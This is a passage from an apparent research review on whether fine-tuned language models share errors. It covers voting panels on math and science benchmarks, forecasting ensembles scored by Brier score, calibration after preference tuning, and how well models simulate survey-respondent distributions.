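The four models beat the better single-model vote on six of the seven sets while using a third as many answers, but the margins are small. They lead by two problems on AIME 2024 and trail by three on AIME 2025. Liu accepts that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. The four-model consensus passed 90.9 per cent of a set of programming tasks, while the best member passed 93.3 per cent.

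Liu also compared mixed panels with equally large panels of repeated samples from one member, averaging the latter results over the four members. This is a fairer test of variety because it keeps the average accuracy of individual answers the same. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 and GPQA the difference was between −0.8 and +3.6 points.

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies therefore comes from their different baselines. Liu mostly compares a mixed panel with repeated samples from one model, and mixing also helped in the Fermi study by that standard. The Colombian study compares its vote with the best model, which mixed panels rarely beat. The range of accuracy within a panel also matters, and the Colombian vote included models with accuracies as low as 57.7 per cent.

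The type of answer explains some of the remaining difference. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can vary widely, while a four-option question has only three wrong answers. Liu's four models never all gave the same wrong answer on AIME, but they did on 3.0 per cent of GPQA questions and 14.3 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions. The MMLU-Pro figure is doubtful, though. The panel got only 46 per cent of those questions right, whereas Chen measured 85 per cent for one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a sample from the same benchmark. Liu's marking may have rejected many correct answers.

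When models tend to give different wrong answers, agreement between them is a useful sign that an answer is correct. All four models gave the same answer on 16 of the 60 AIME problems, and all 16 answers were correct. On MATH-500 they were unanimous on 85 per cent of the problems, and 99.5 per cent of those answers were correct.

Choosing the members carefully can also help. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models' errors were independent, the best panel of a given size for yes-or-no questions would consist of the most accurate models. Because errors are correlated, they instead added whichever model contributed the most new information about the right answer. On three data sets, this did better than choosing by accuracy, but it requires questions with known answers to estimate what each model contributes.

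### Faulty questions and faulty marking

Some apparent shared mistakes are grading errors. Liu inspected the six GPQA questions on which all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. On two of them, the answer was correct but worded differently from the answer key. On a third, the models gave an energy per mole and the key gave the same quantity per gram. Liu counts this as a genuine shared error because the models followed the same convention, but another marker might have accepted the answer.

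Marking probably also explains why all 67 models in a larger pool of Chen's were marked wrong on the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems. In Liu's experiment, Qwen3 tried all 500 problems twelve times each and solved all but seven at least once, so it must have solved at least ten of Chen's 17. Liu's software recognised different ways of writing the same expression, and Chen's may have been stricter.

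Faulty answer keys aren't the main cause of the shared mistakes in the Fermi study. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 per cent of the questions as possibly having a wrong key, and removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3 per cent.

Some of the questions were also faulty. Of the ten hardest Colombian questions, two asked about a document that the models were not given, one depended on a 2024 court ruling that, according to the paper, came after the models' training data, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". On two more, the right answer was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a more specific option.

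The multiple-choice format can create its own pattern of errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* reports that, in a test of 24 models, the largest common pattern apart from overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When the researcher rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letters and did not follow the content. This pattern came mostly from one very small model. Multiple choice can also hide shared ignorance, because with enough models, one is likely to guess right. When Chen asked the GPQA questions without options, every model failed on the same 12.7 per cent of them.

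### Shared text, shared teachers or shared tuning

Shared training text is a plausible cause of the remaining errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that base models can reproduce factual mistakes from their training text, and that post-training reduces some of these, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Tuning could therefore remove shared mistakes as well as add them. In one of Liu's GPQA cases, all four models linked an absorption line to the hydrogen signal that textbooks usually associate with it, but the expected answer was different. The models seem to have learned this association from similar texts.

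Two models may also learn the same errors from a third, since many developers train on answers written by other companies' models. Kim and colleagues found one pair, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, that gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. They know of no publicly stated connection between the two. The models appear to have a common origin, but they could as easily have been built from the same earlier model as trained on the same model's answers.

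Evidence is mixed on whether related models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found more agreement within companies, but Fortuna and Bertalanič couldn't distinguish pairs from the same family from other pairs. In the Colombian study, Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But that grouping also counted agreement on right answers, and two models that are 87 and 90 per cent accurate must both be right on at least 77 per cent of questions, even if they are unrelated.

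Of these studies, only *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compares base models with their tuned versions. It measures similarity as

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the chance that two models agree when each draws an option from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. The term c_exp is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that give the correct option the same average probability as these two do. Unrelated models score 0 and identical, fully confident ones score 1. The results for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were:

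| Pair | Base versions | Tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 and Mistral v0.3 | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral v0.3 | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 and Falcon3 Mamba | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Similarity rose in all five pairs. Falcon3 Mamba has a different architecture from the other models, so the increase doesn't require a shared architecture. It doesn't seem to require preference tuning of both models either. Mistral's similarity to Falcon3 rose about as much as the RLHF-tuned Llama's did, although Jang and colleagues found only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in the Mistral developers' description.

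The increase may not reflect new shared mistakes, because κ also depends on how confident the models are. Suppose two models always favour the same option as each other on four-option questions, and are right half the time. If each gives its favourite a probability of 0.4 and the other options 0.2 each, κ is 0.04. If tuning raises the favourite to 0.7 and lowers the others to 0.1 each, κ rises to 0.33, although neither model has changed any of its preferred answers. The tuned versions may also be more accurate, and more accurate models tend to be more similar. The paper matched accuracy between families to within 5 per cent, but not between base and tuned versions.

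Question difficulty seems less important for the broader trend towards similarity among capable models. The paper sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly and found that average similarity was nearly the same at every level, rising slightly for the hardest questions. Tempting wrong options could still contribute, because equally hard questions can differ in how many models make the same mistake.

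Researchers could separate these causes with different experiments:

- To isolate the effect of the test, they could rotate the options, ask the same questions without options, and have people check every answer that all the models supposedly got wrong.
- To isolate the effect of training text, they could compare base models trained on different collections, or add a false claim to one collection and leave it out of another.
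- For the effect of a common teacher, they could fine-tune two different base models on answers from one teacher, then repeat the training with a separate teacher for each.
- For the effect of preference tuning, they could give two base models the same SFT examples and then tune copies of each on either the same preference data or different data.

Existing models allow an easier version of the last test. Jang and colleagues followed one family of models from stage to stage, and the same approach would work for two. Olmo 3 and the Llama-based Tülu 3 both have public versions from before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). Using Kim and colleagues' measure, researchers could count how often the two models choose the same wrong answer at each stage, on questions that both get wrong at every stage. This would avoid the problem with confidence, because it counts only the chosen answers,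 and would keep the set of questions fixed as accuracy improves. A jump after DPO would suggest that preference tuning makes the models' mistakes more alike. However, the two families come from the same institute and may share tuning data, so the result might not apply to models from rival companies.

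## Do forecast ensembles suffer?

An average of several models' forecasts reliably beats a typical model in the group and sometimes beats the best one. But nearly all of these ensembles consist of tuned models, so we can't tell from their success whether tuning has made the ensembles better or worse.

### A crowd of twelve models

Most forecasting studies use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an ensemble gives an interest-rate cut a 35 per cent chance, it scores 0.35², or about 0.12, if the cut doesn't happen and 0.65², or about 0.42, if it does. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

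Schoenegger and colleagues tested twelve models on 31 tournament questions in 2023 and 2024, and the models' median forecast had an average score of 0.20. This was significantly better than 0.25 and statistically indistinguishable from the 0.19 scored by a crowd of 925 people. With so few questions, though, the study could only rule out a difference of more than about 0.08 between the two crowds. Individually, the twelve models averaged about 0.23, so the ensemble beat its typical member, but it didn't beat GPT-4, which scored 0.15. GPT-4's lead over most of the other models could have been luck, but most people would have picked GPT-4 at the time.

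The models shared a lean towards "yes", which averaging can't remove. Their forecasts averaged 57 per cent, but only 14 of the 31 events (45 per cent) happened. A gap of 12 points over 31 questions could be chance, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found the same lean over 568 questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro overestimated the chance of "yes" by an average of 12, 7 and 14 points respectively. Neither study tested whether tuning causes the lean.

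### Ten runs of one system

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. In each run, a model searches the news, choosing each search based on what it has already found, and then gives a probability. On one set of questions, a single run scored 0.1182 and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140, which is 3.6 per cent lower (lower is better). On another set, most of the gain came from the first five runs.

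The difference between these two scores shows how much the runs varied. Averaging N independent runs removes a share 1 − 1/N of the variance between them, so the variance was 0.0042/0.9, or 0.0047, which is a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The average of unlimited runs would score about 0.1135, and so would a single run if tuning removed the spread without changing the average forecast.

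The average might well change, because the runs differ in more than wording. Alur and colleagues mention runs that miss a key piece of information or rely too heavily on the wrong base rate (how often similar events have happened before). When runs find different articles, their average draws on more evidence than any single run had. A model that always ran the same searches would lose this benefit. The paper doesn't separate the variation due to search from that due to sampling, but on 64 live prediction markets, the system scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without it (lower is better).

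Having a model combine the ten forecasts worked only when it ran new searches to settle the points on which the runs disagreed, which improved the score to 0.1125. When it just read the forecasts and wrote its own, it gave too much weight to outliers and scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average.

### Ensembles of different models

Aitchison and colleagues worked out which forecasts to combine when the budget allows only five. They used 113 questions from a 2025 tournament and five models: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open OpenAI model given further reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. They scored all 101 possible combinations with at most three forecasts from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

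Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace. The best ensemble without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where forecasting 50 per cent for every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were similar enough for one to replace the other. Grok was only the third most accurate model alone, but its forecasts differed more from the rest. The specially trained model's forecasts were also distinctive, so further training doesn't always make models more alike. These margins are uncertain, since Aitchison and colleagues chose the best ensemble on the same 113 questions they scored it on and gave no confidence intervals.

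Two weaker models combined can sometimes beat a stronger one. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 forecasters in 16 overlapping groups, using public data from the ForecastBench benchmark. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model when their forecasts were combined using weights learned from separate training questions. With a plain average, this happened in 8 groups. But each group had about 70 pairs on average, and only 28 per cent of all pairs succeeded with learned weights and 6 per cent with a plain average. Peng and colleagues identified the successful pairs from their test scores, so someone who had to choose a pair in advance would do less well. Still, the plain average beat both of its members for 66 per cent of pairs, and the weighted average did so for 96 per cent. Using more than two or three models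 added little.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports a larger test, with 4,974 questions. The best single model scored 0.0946, and a pool of models with optimised weights scored 0.0873, about 8 per cent lower.

Ensembles have gained less elsewhere. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast football matches and scored between 0.506 and 0.546 (these scores are higher because they add up the errors for win, draw and loss). The plain average of their forecasts beat the average model by only 0.0047. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, that gain equals the models' disagreement, so they disagreed very little. They may have agreed because they had already used most of the available information, since the best of them did as well as the bookmakers.

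Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had models compare 30 Kickstarter projects two at a time and ranked the projects by how much money they were expected to raise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual one, and no ensemble did better. The human evaluators' correlations were between 0.04 and 0.45. With only 30 projects, part of the top model's lead over a large field was probably luck, which made this a hard test for the ensembles.

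An ensemble can do worse than always answering 50 per cent. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, fifteen models without search gave probabilities for 94 events that were settled after their training data ended. Their plain average scored 0.313, where lower is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Learned weights brought the score down to 0.241. The paper credits this to diversity, because the weights tended to be larger for models whose errors were less correlated with the others' and had almost no relation to accuracy. But always answering 50 per cent could have produced most of the improvement, from 0.313 to 0.25. The learned weights still added some information, since the weighted forecasts ranked events better than chance and the plain average did not.

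### Why a correlation of 0.77 is not surprising

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome. The errors of its three models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, and the paper concludes that the three are effectively a single oracle with some noise. But calculating the errors means subtracting the same outcome from every model's forecast, which makes the errors correlated even when the forecasters have nothing in common.

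Suppose two forecasters know nothing about the events. Each says 50 per cent plus some independent noise, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and 40 per cent of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, and this part is the same in both errors. The noise has a variance of 0.0225 and is different in each. The correlation between the errors is therefore

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.0225) = 0.91.

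Two independent guessers would thus have a higher correlation than the three models do. The correlation falls as forecasters become more accurate. If the same two forecasters averaged 90 per cent for events that happened and 10 per cent for those that didn't, with the same noise, their correlation would be 0.30. The paper contrasts its 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but some of that gap could come from differences in accuracy or in the questions.

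The raw correlation is still useful for calculating how much averaging lowers the Brier score. The correlations, along with each model's score and average bias, which the paper also reports, imply that the average of the three forecasts would score about 0.150. The models scored 0.175 on average, and the best, Claude, scored 0.161. The averaged forecast would therefore beat every individual model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single oracle. Some of the outcomes were probably in the models' training data, which makes all of these scores look better than they should.

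A better measure would compare the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. The two guessers would then have a correlation of zero. But two well-informed forecasters would still correlate, because both would give higher probabilities to events that looked likelier at the time. This correlation would reflect shared knowledge rather than shared error, so the measure should also control for how likely each event looked on the evidence. A good human forecast can approximate this. The human community forecast in this data set scored 0.084, far better than any of the models. Researchers could predict each model's forecast from the outcome and the community forecast, then correlate the residuals between models. A high correlation would mean that the models depart from a good forecast in the same direction.

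### Models and skilled humans

Alur and colleagues report that their system matched superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy, on ForecastBench. On 1,610 questions from an actively traded prediction market, the system scored 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111. A combination of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, better than either alone.

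The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2023, when Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 the human crowd's median forecast. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14, but averaging its original forecast with the human median did better, at 0.13.

In the 2026 results, AI forecasters had caught up with skilled humans on some sets of questions but still trailed the best outside forecasts on others. The best model matched the bookmakers on football. On the 4,974 questions of *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, a calibrated forecast from outside the models scored 0.0757, clearly better than the 0.0873 of the best pool of models. Adding the models to that forecast lowered its score by only about 3 per cent. Newer models are already in use, so the gap may be smaller by now.

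### What tuning does to calibration

Researchers can check forecasts for calibration much as they check votes. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and how often events given that probability happen.

The concern about tuning dates to 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after RLHF. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in several preference-tuned models, which were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, with calibration errors of 14 to 20 per cent. They think that preference tuning teaches a model to favour one answer more strongly than the raters did, and that this carries over to how it chooses among options A to D. Further fine-tuning on question-answering data reduced the error to between 2 and 7 per cent.

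This doesn't transfer directly to forecasting. On a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence is the probability it gives to an answer letter such as A, while in a forecast it is a number the model writes. A model that writes "60 per cent" every time it sees a given question has no spread, but it is perfectly calibrated if such events happen 60 per cent of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether models' written forecasts are too cautious or too confident. Alur and colleagues say that models hedge too much, such as giving 60 per cent when 85 would be right, and suspect that RLHF is the cause. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite on prediction markets, where leading models were overconfident and the versions that reason at length were worse.

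To correct the hedging, Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of each averaged forecast by √3, or about 1.73. This turns 60 per cent into 67 and 85 per cent into 95. It lowered the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger improvement than they got from averaging ten runs. But they didn't test a model without RLHF, so their results can't show whether RLHF caused the hedging. The best multiplier for human superforecasters' predictions was almost the same, 1.72, which suggests that similar hedging can occur without RLHF. Averaging may explain part of it, because it pulls forecasts towards the middle.

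Better calibration also has limited value when a model knows little. The Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score for always giving the overall frequency of "yes", and discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. For Claude Opus on events after its training data ended, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports a score of 0.193, which is calibration error (0.012) minus discrimination (0.034) plus uncertainty (0.215). Perfect calibration would improve the score only to 0.181.

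The effect of training on calibration depends on what it rewards. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that RLVR with a simple right-or-wrong reward treats a confident error the same as a cautious guess, so calibration can get worse while accuracy improves. A penalty based on the Brier score avoids this. If an event has probability p and the model says f, the expected penalty is

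p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²,

which is smallest when f equals p, so the model does best by reporting the true probability.

Several groups have improved forecasts by training on past events:

- In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training on about 2,100 questions cut a small open model's calibration error from 0.099 to 0.065 when it could see the market price, and from 0.170 to 0.103 when it had neither the price nor search.
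- In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), an ensemble of forecasts from a model trained with RLVR was more accurate and better calibrated than leading reasoning models on 1,265 market questions.
- In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), fine-tuning made the model Phi-4 bolder. The share of its forecasts that scored below 0.05 rose from 21 to 36 per cent, while the share that scored above 0.5 rose only from 7 to 9 per cent.

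Training details can undo such gains. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that a common way of rescaling rewards changes which probability gets the highest reward. In its experiments, this made the forecasts worse even though accuracy hardly changed.

### Ensembles before and after tuning

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of base-model ensembles with ensembles of their tuned versions on real future events, or a test of a mixture of the two. The closest study is *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). In it, copies of a model choose between a true and a false answer to questions from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rather than predict future events.

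Begin and colleagues measured how strongly the copies' errors correlated across questions. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the correlation rose from 0.47 after SFT to 0.75 after DPO. They found a correlation of 0.70 for a tuned Llama model, at which ten copies would be equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters. They conclude that preference tuning undermines markets made up of such models. In their simulated market, ten copies got 67.6 per cent of questions right and a single copy got 70.2 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

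As in Bay and Yearick's data, a correlation of this kind reflects the fact that some questions are harder than others. It rises whenever a model answers each question more consistently, whether its answers are right or wrong, so it doesn't show whether the ensemble got worse. The published figures do allow an estimate of that. Let the share of ten answers that pick an option be the ensemble's probability for it. If a single answer is wrong with probability m and the correlation is ρ, the expected Brier score is

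m² + ρm(1 − m) + (1 − ρ)m(1 − m)/10.

This is the earlier formula μ² + A + B/N, with m as the overall bias. The table applies it to the four comparisons that the data allow. The last column pulls every forecast towards 50 per cent by the fixed proportion that gives the lowest score:

| Models compared | Error correlation | Brier score, one answer | Ten answers | Ten answers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
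| Llama 3.1 8B, base → fully tuned | 0.36 → 0.65 | 0.413 → 0.305 | 0.274 → 0.238 | 0.233 → 0.198 |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT → DPO | 0.56 → 0.80 | 0.356 → 0.333 | 0.265 → 0.293 | 0.217 → 0.217 |
| Tülu 3 70B, SFT → DPO | 0.47 → 0.75 | 0.321 → 0.219 | 0.216 → 0.180 | 0.195 → 0.156 |
| Llama 3 8B from Princeton, SFT → DPO | 0.18 → 0.64 | 0.457 → 0.412 | 0.274 → 0.333 | 0.243 → 0.239 |

The correlation rose in all four cases, but the average of ten answers got worse in only two. In both, DPO improved single answers, but the copies had become more unanimous on questions they got wrong, so the ensemble was too confident.

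Once the correction makes the forecasts less extreme, the ensemble after tuning is at least as good as the one before in every row. So in these cases DPO seems to have damaged the ensemble's calibration without reducing the information in its answers.

These estimates are rough. Each trial had only 50 questions, the Princeton model was barely better than guessing before DPO, and the correction uses the same results it is scored on. TruthfulQA focuses on misconceptions, which may exaggerate how often copies share a mistake. The copies here also pick an answer, while a real forecaster can give a probability, such as 60 per cent.

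The same comparison on real events would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give the public Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 checkpoints the same news articles about events after their training data ended. They could then average ten forecasts per question from each checkpoint, recalibrate the averages on a separate set of questions, and compare the Brier scores of the checkpoints from before and after DPO.

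## Can tuned models stand in for a population of respondents?

Tuned models can roughly estimate how a population divides on a question, but they do this better when asked for the percentages than when they play one respondent at a time. Simulated respondents with the same background answer too much alike, and those with different backgrounds often differ too much. Preference tuning is less clearly the cause, because base models also do badly, though for a different reason.

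### Three targets

A simulated poll can aim to reproduce the average answer, the distribution of answers, or the differences between and within groups. Suppose the townspeople rate the parking charge from 0 to 10, half of them are drivers, and people disagree widely within each group. The table compares the real town with two simulations:

| Poll | Drivers' average | Non-drivers' average | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | Total variance |
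|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real town | 4 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Everyone says 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drivers all say 2, non-drivers all say 8 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

All three polls average 5. The simulation in which everyone says 5 gets nothing else right. The one in which drivers say 2 and non-drivers say 8 also gets the total variance right, but its gap between the groups is three times too wide, and it shows no disagreement within either group. A council could use either simulation if it only wanted to know whether the charge is popular, but both would mislead it about how drivers feel.

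### GPT-4o on a hundred opinion questions

Jang and colleagues tested simulated respondents on 100 questions from OpinionQA, which draws on Pew Research Center surveys. Each question had five ordered options. They wrote 100 personas specifying race, sex, age, education, income and party, in combinations taken from a Pew survey. GPT-4o answered each question once as each persona, at temperature 1.

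The pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from Pew's results, so 46 of every 100 simulated respondents would have to change their answer to match. With only 100 draws and five options, even a perfect simulation would be off by chance, but only by about 0.08 at most. The choice of personas didn't explain the gap either, since the distance was not significantly different (0.48) when Jang and colleagues copied the personas from people who had answered each question.

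They then measured how much one persona's answers varied by asking each of five personas the same 20 questions 50 times. In 57 per cent of the 100 persona-question pairs, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times, and in 80 per cent it gave the same answer more than 90 per cent of the time. These fixed answers can still add up to the right poll totals if the backstories differ enough. But many real people who share all six of a persona's demographic details disagree with each other, while repeated runs of that persona mostly give the same answer.

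GPT-4o did much better when Jang and colleagues dropped the personas and asked it, in a single call, what percentage of the population would choose each option. The distance fell to 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where these estimates were least accurate, they were closer than the pooled personas (0.34 against 0.49). Estimates were also more accurate than pooled personas for three open models on 24 other Pew questions with two to four options, though the gap was smaller than for GPT-4o (0.18 against 0.25 for one model and 0.20 against 0.36 for another). But each estimate is a single forecast of the poll's result. It doesn't provide the answers from individual residents that a simulated society or a study of how opinions combine would need.

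For those uses, Jang and colleagues kept the personas and varied the rest of the prompt. Each call used one of four option orders, one of three question phrasings and one of three persona positions, all chosen at random. This cut the distance by 21 per cent, from 0.46 to 0.36, with the same number of calls.

Almost any added randomness would bring answers this concentrated closer to a real distribution, but two further results suggest that the improvement reflects more than that. The difference between Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning personas was in the same direction as the real difference on 76 per cent of questions, up from 64 per cent. In two open models, the pooled answers also moved closer to the distribution each model gave when asked to describe the population, and ended up closer to it than to an even split. Changing only spaces and punctuation had little or no effect.

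These survey results can't show that tuning caused the failure, because OpenAI hasn't released a base version of GPT-4o to compare it with. Jang and colleagues' stage-by-stage comparison used stated odds, not survey questions.

### Base and tuned models on twenty data sets

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of base and tuned models at predicting human answers. It tested 45 models on 20 data sets covering opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality tests, with participants from more than 130 countries. Each model had to predict how a group, such as all the American online workers in a study, divided among the options.

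Let P be the human distribution, Q the model's prediction, and U an even split among the options. With TVD standing for total variation distance, the score is

S = 100 × [1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)].

A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even split scores 0. If 80 per cent of people support the parking charge and the model predicts 70 per cent, the score is 100 × (1 − 0.10/0.30), or 67. The formula divides by zero when people are evenly split, so Hu and colleagues instead divided by the average of TVD(P, U) over the whole data set.

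The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero, worse than an even split. Tuned models generally beat their base versions above about 10 billion parameters. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 13.3 before tuning and 27.6 after, and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 went from 15.9 to 19.8 after DPO. Small tuned models generally scored below their base versions. The tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, for example, scored −21.4.

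The effect of tuning also depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log k,

where p_i is the share of people choosing option i and k is the number of options. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people divide evenly. Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning added up to 40 points on questions with strong consensus. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. With two options, an entropy of 0.8 means a split of about 76 to 24, so the questions on which tuning did harm include many that a pollster would care about.

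Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to RLHF concentrating probability on a few favoured answers. They also split the effect of tuning on the score into −1.74 points through lower entropy and a remaining +6.46 points, which they attribute mainly to better instruction-following.

However, Hu and colleagues measured the two kinds of model differently. They read the probabilities of the option letters from base models, but had tuned models describe the distribution of answers in percentages, because this worked consistently better for tuned models. That is reasonable for getting the best result from each model, but it combines the effect of tuning with the effect of asking for a description, which by itself halved GPT-4o's error in the experiment by Jang and colleagues. The +6.46 points may include a good deal of that advantage. And since no model answered as one respondent at a time, a higher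 score doesn't show that tuned models are better simulated respondents in the usual sense.

The crossover at 0.8 doesn't show that base models understand divided opinion, either. Suppose the data set's average distance from an even split is 0.3. One model always predicts 50–50, whatever the question. Another always knows which side is more popular but gives it 80 per cent every time:

| People's split | Normalised entropy | Score for 50–50 | Score for 80–20 | Difference |
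|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 0.29 | −50 | 50 | +100 |
| 80–20 | 0.72 | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| 65–35 | 0.93 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 55–45 | 0.99 | 83 | 17 | −67 |

The 80–20 model does better when people mostly agree and worse when they are closely divided, much like the real tuned models, even though its rival has no information about people's opinions. Real base models do have some, since the better ones score well above zero on average, but part of their lead on divided questions could come from spreading their answers widely. The tuned models' worse results on divided questions still matter to users, because a model that reports an 80–20 split in a town divided 55–45 is badly wrong.

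### What a base model's variety is worth

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, give good reason to doubt that the variety in base models' answers reflects a population. They put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models and read the probabilities each model assigned to the option letters. Every model favoured the letter A, and some small ones chose it almost regardless of the question.

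They then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options, which removes any preference for a letter or position. After averaging, the base models' answers split almost evenly on every question. This roughly matches how Americans answer when asked their sex, but not when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, since almost all of them answer no.

Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but they were not consistently closer to the census. Tuning clearly helped only the larger models. Even the answers of GPT-4, the most accurate model, were closer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions. Tuning also barely changed the models' preference for the letter A.

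A model that always answers 50–50 can seem to represent one group better than another just because that group is more evenly divided. If women divide 55–45 on the parking charge and men divide 80–20, the model will seem to represent women better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models appeared closest to whichever groups were most evenly divided, in both opinion surveys and the census. Earlier studies had taken such similarities as evidence of whose views the models had learned.

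These models answered without a persona, so a base model might still give sensible answers when it has a detailed backstory to continue, which is how Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3. But the results do show that when a tuned model's answers vary too little, switching to a base model can produce answers whose spread contains almost no information.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, read option probabilities from base and tuned models in the same way and compared them with Americans' answers to 741 questions from international opinion surveys. They used Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. The table also gives the unnormalised entropy of the models' answers. The entropy of Americans' answers was 0.99.

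| Models, base → tuned | Entropy | Distance from Americans | Distance after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Tülu (SFT only) | 1.38 → 0.67 | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B → chat version | 1.20 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B → chat version | 1.19 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B → chat version | 1.40 → 0.81 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.61 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) → GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.24 → 0.76 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.59 |

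In every pair, the tuned model's answers were further from Americans' answers than the base model's were. The difference was very small for the OpenAI models, and it is uncertain whether one of them was built from the other. The base models' answers were too spread out, and the tuned models' were too concentrated. The Tülu row again shows that SFT can have this effect without any preference tuning.

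The last column comes from a check in which Sorensen and colleagues randomly reassigned each model's probabilities to the options. This keeps the spread of the answers but removes any information about which options are popular. The distances rose in every case, so the original probabilities of both base and tuned models reflected people's opinions to some extent. But the gap between base and tuned models hardly changed. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it was 0.16 both before and after the shuffle.

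The shuffle hurt the tuned model about as much as the base model, or more. If tuning had removed models' knowledge of which answers are popular, the shuffle should have hurt the base model more and narrowed the gap. The tuned models' disadvantage here therefore seems to come mostly from putting too much probability on one option, which agrees with the finding that GPT-4o can describe a distribution that it doesn't reproduce. Sorensen and colleagues conclude more cautiously that spread explains some of the similarity and that the question needs further study.

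### A best guess also narrows the spread

Methods without a language model can lose variance too. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a 2024 survey of Taiwanese voters. They gave three open models each respondent's answers to 28 questions and five demographic details, then had the models predict that person's answers to 14 other questions. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, on about 960 other respondents.

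Averaged over the questions, the standard deviation of the random forest's predictions was 72 per cent of that of the real answers. For the language models, the figures were 67, 84 and 85 per cent. For a simpler statistical model that used only the demographic details, the figure was 38 per cent. The language models' prompts stated how the population as a whole had answered, which gave them some help.

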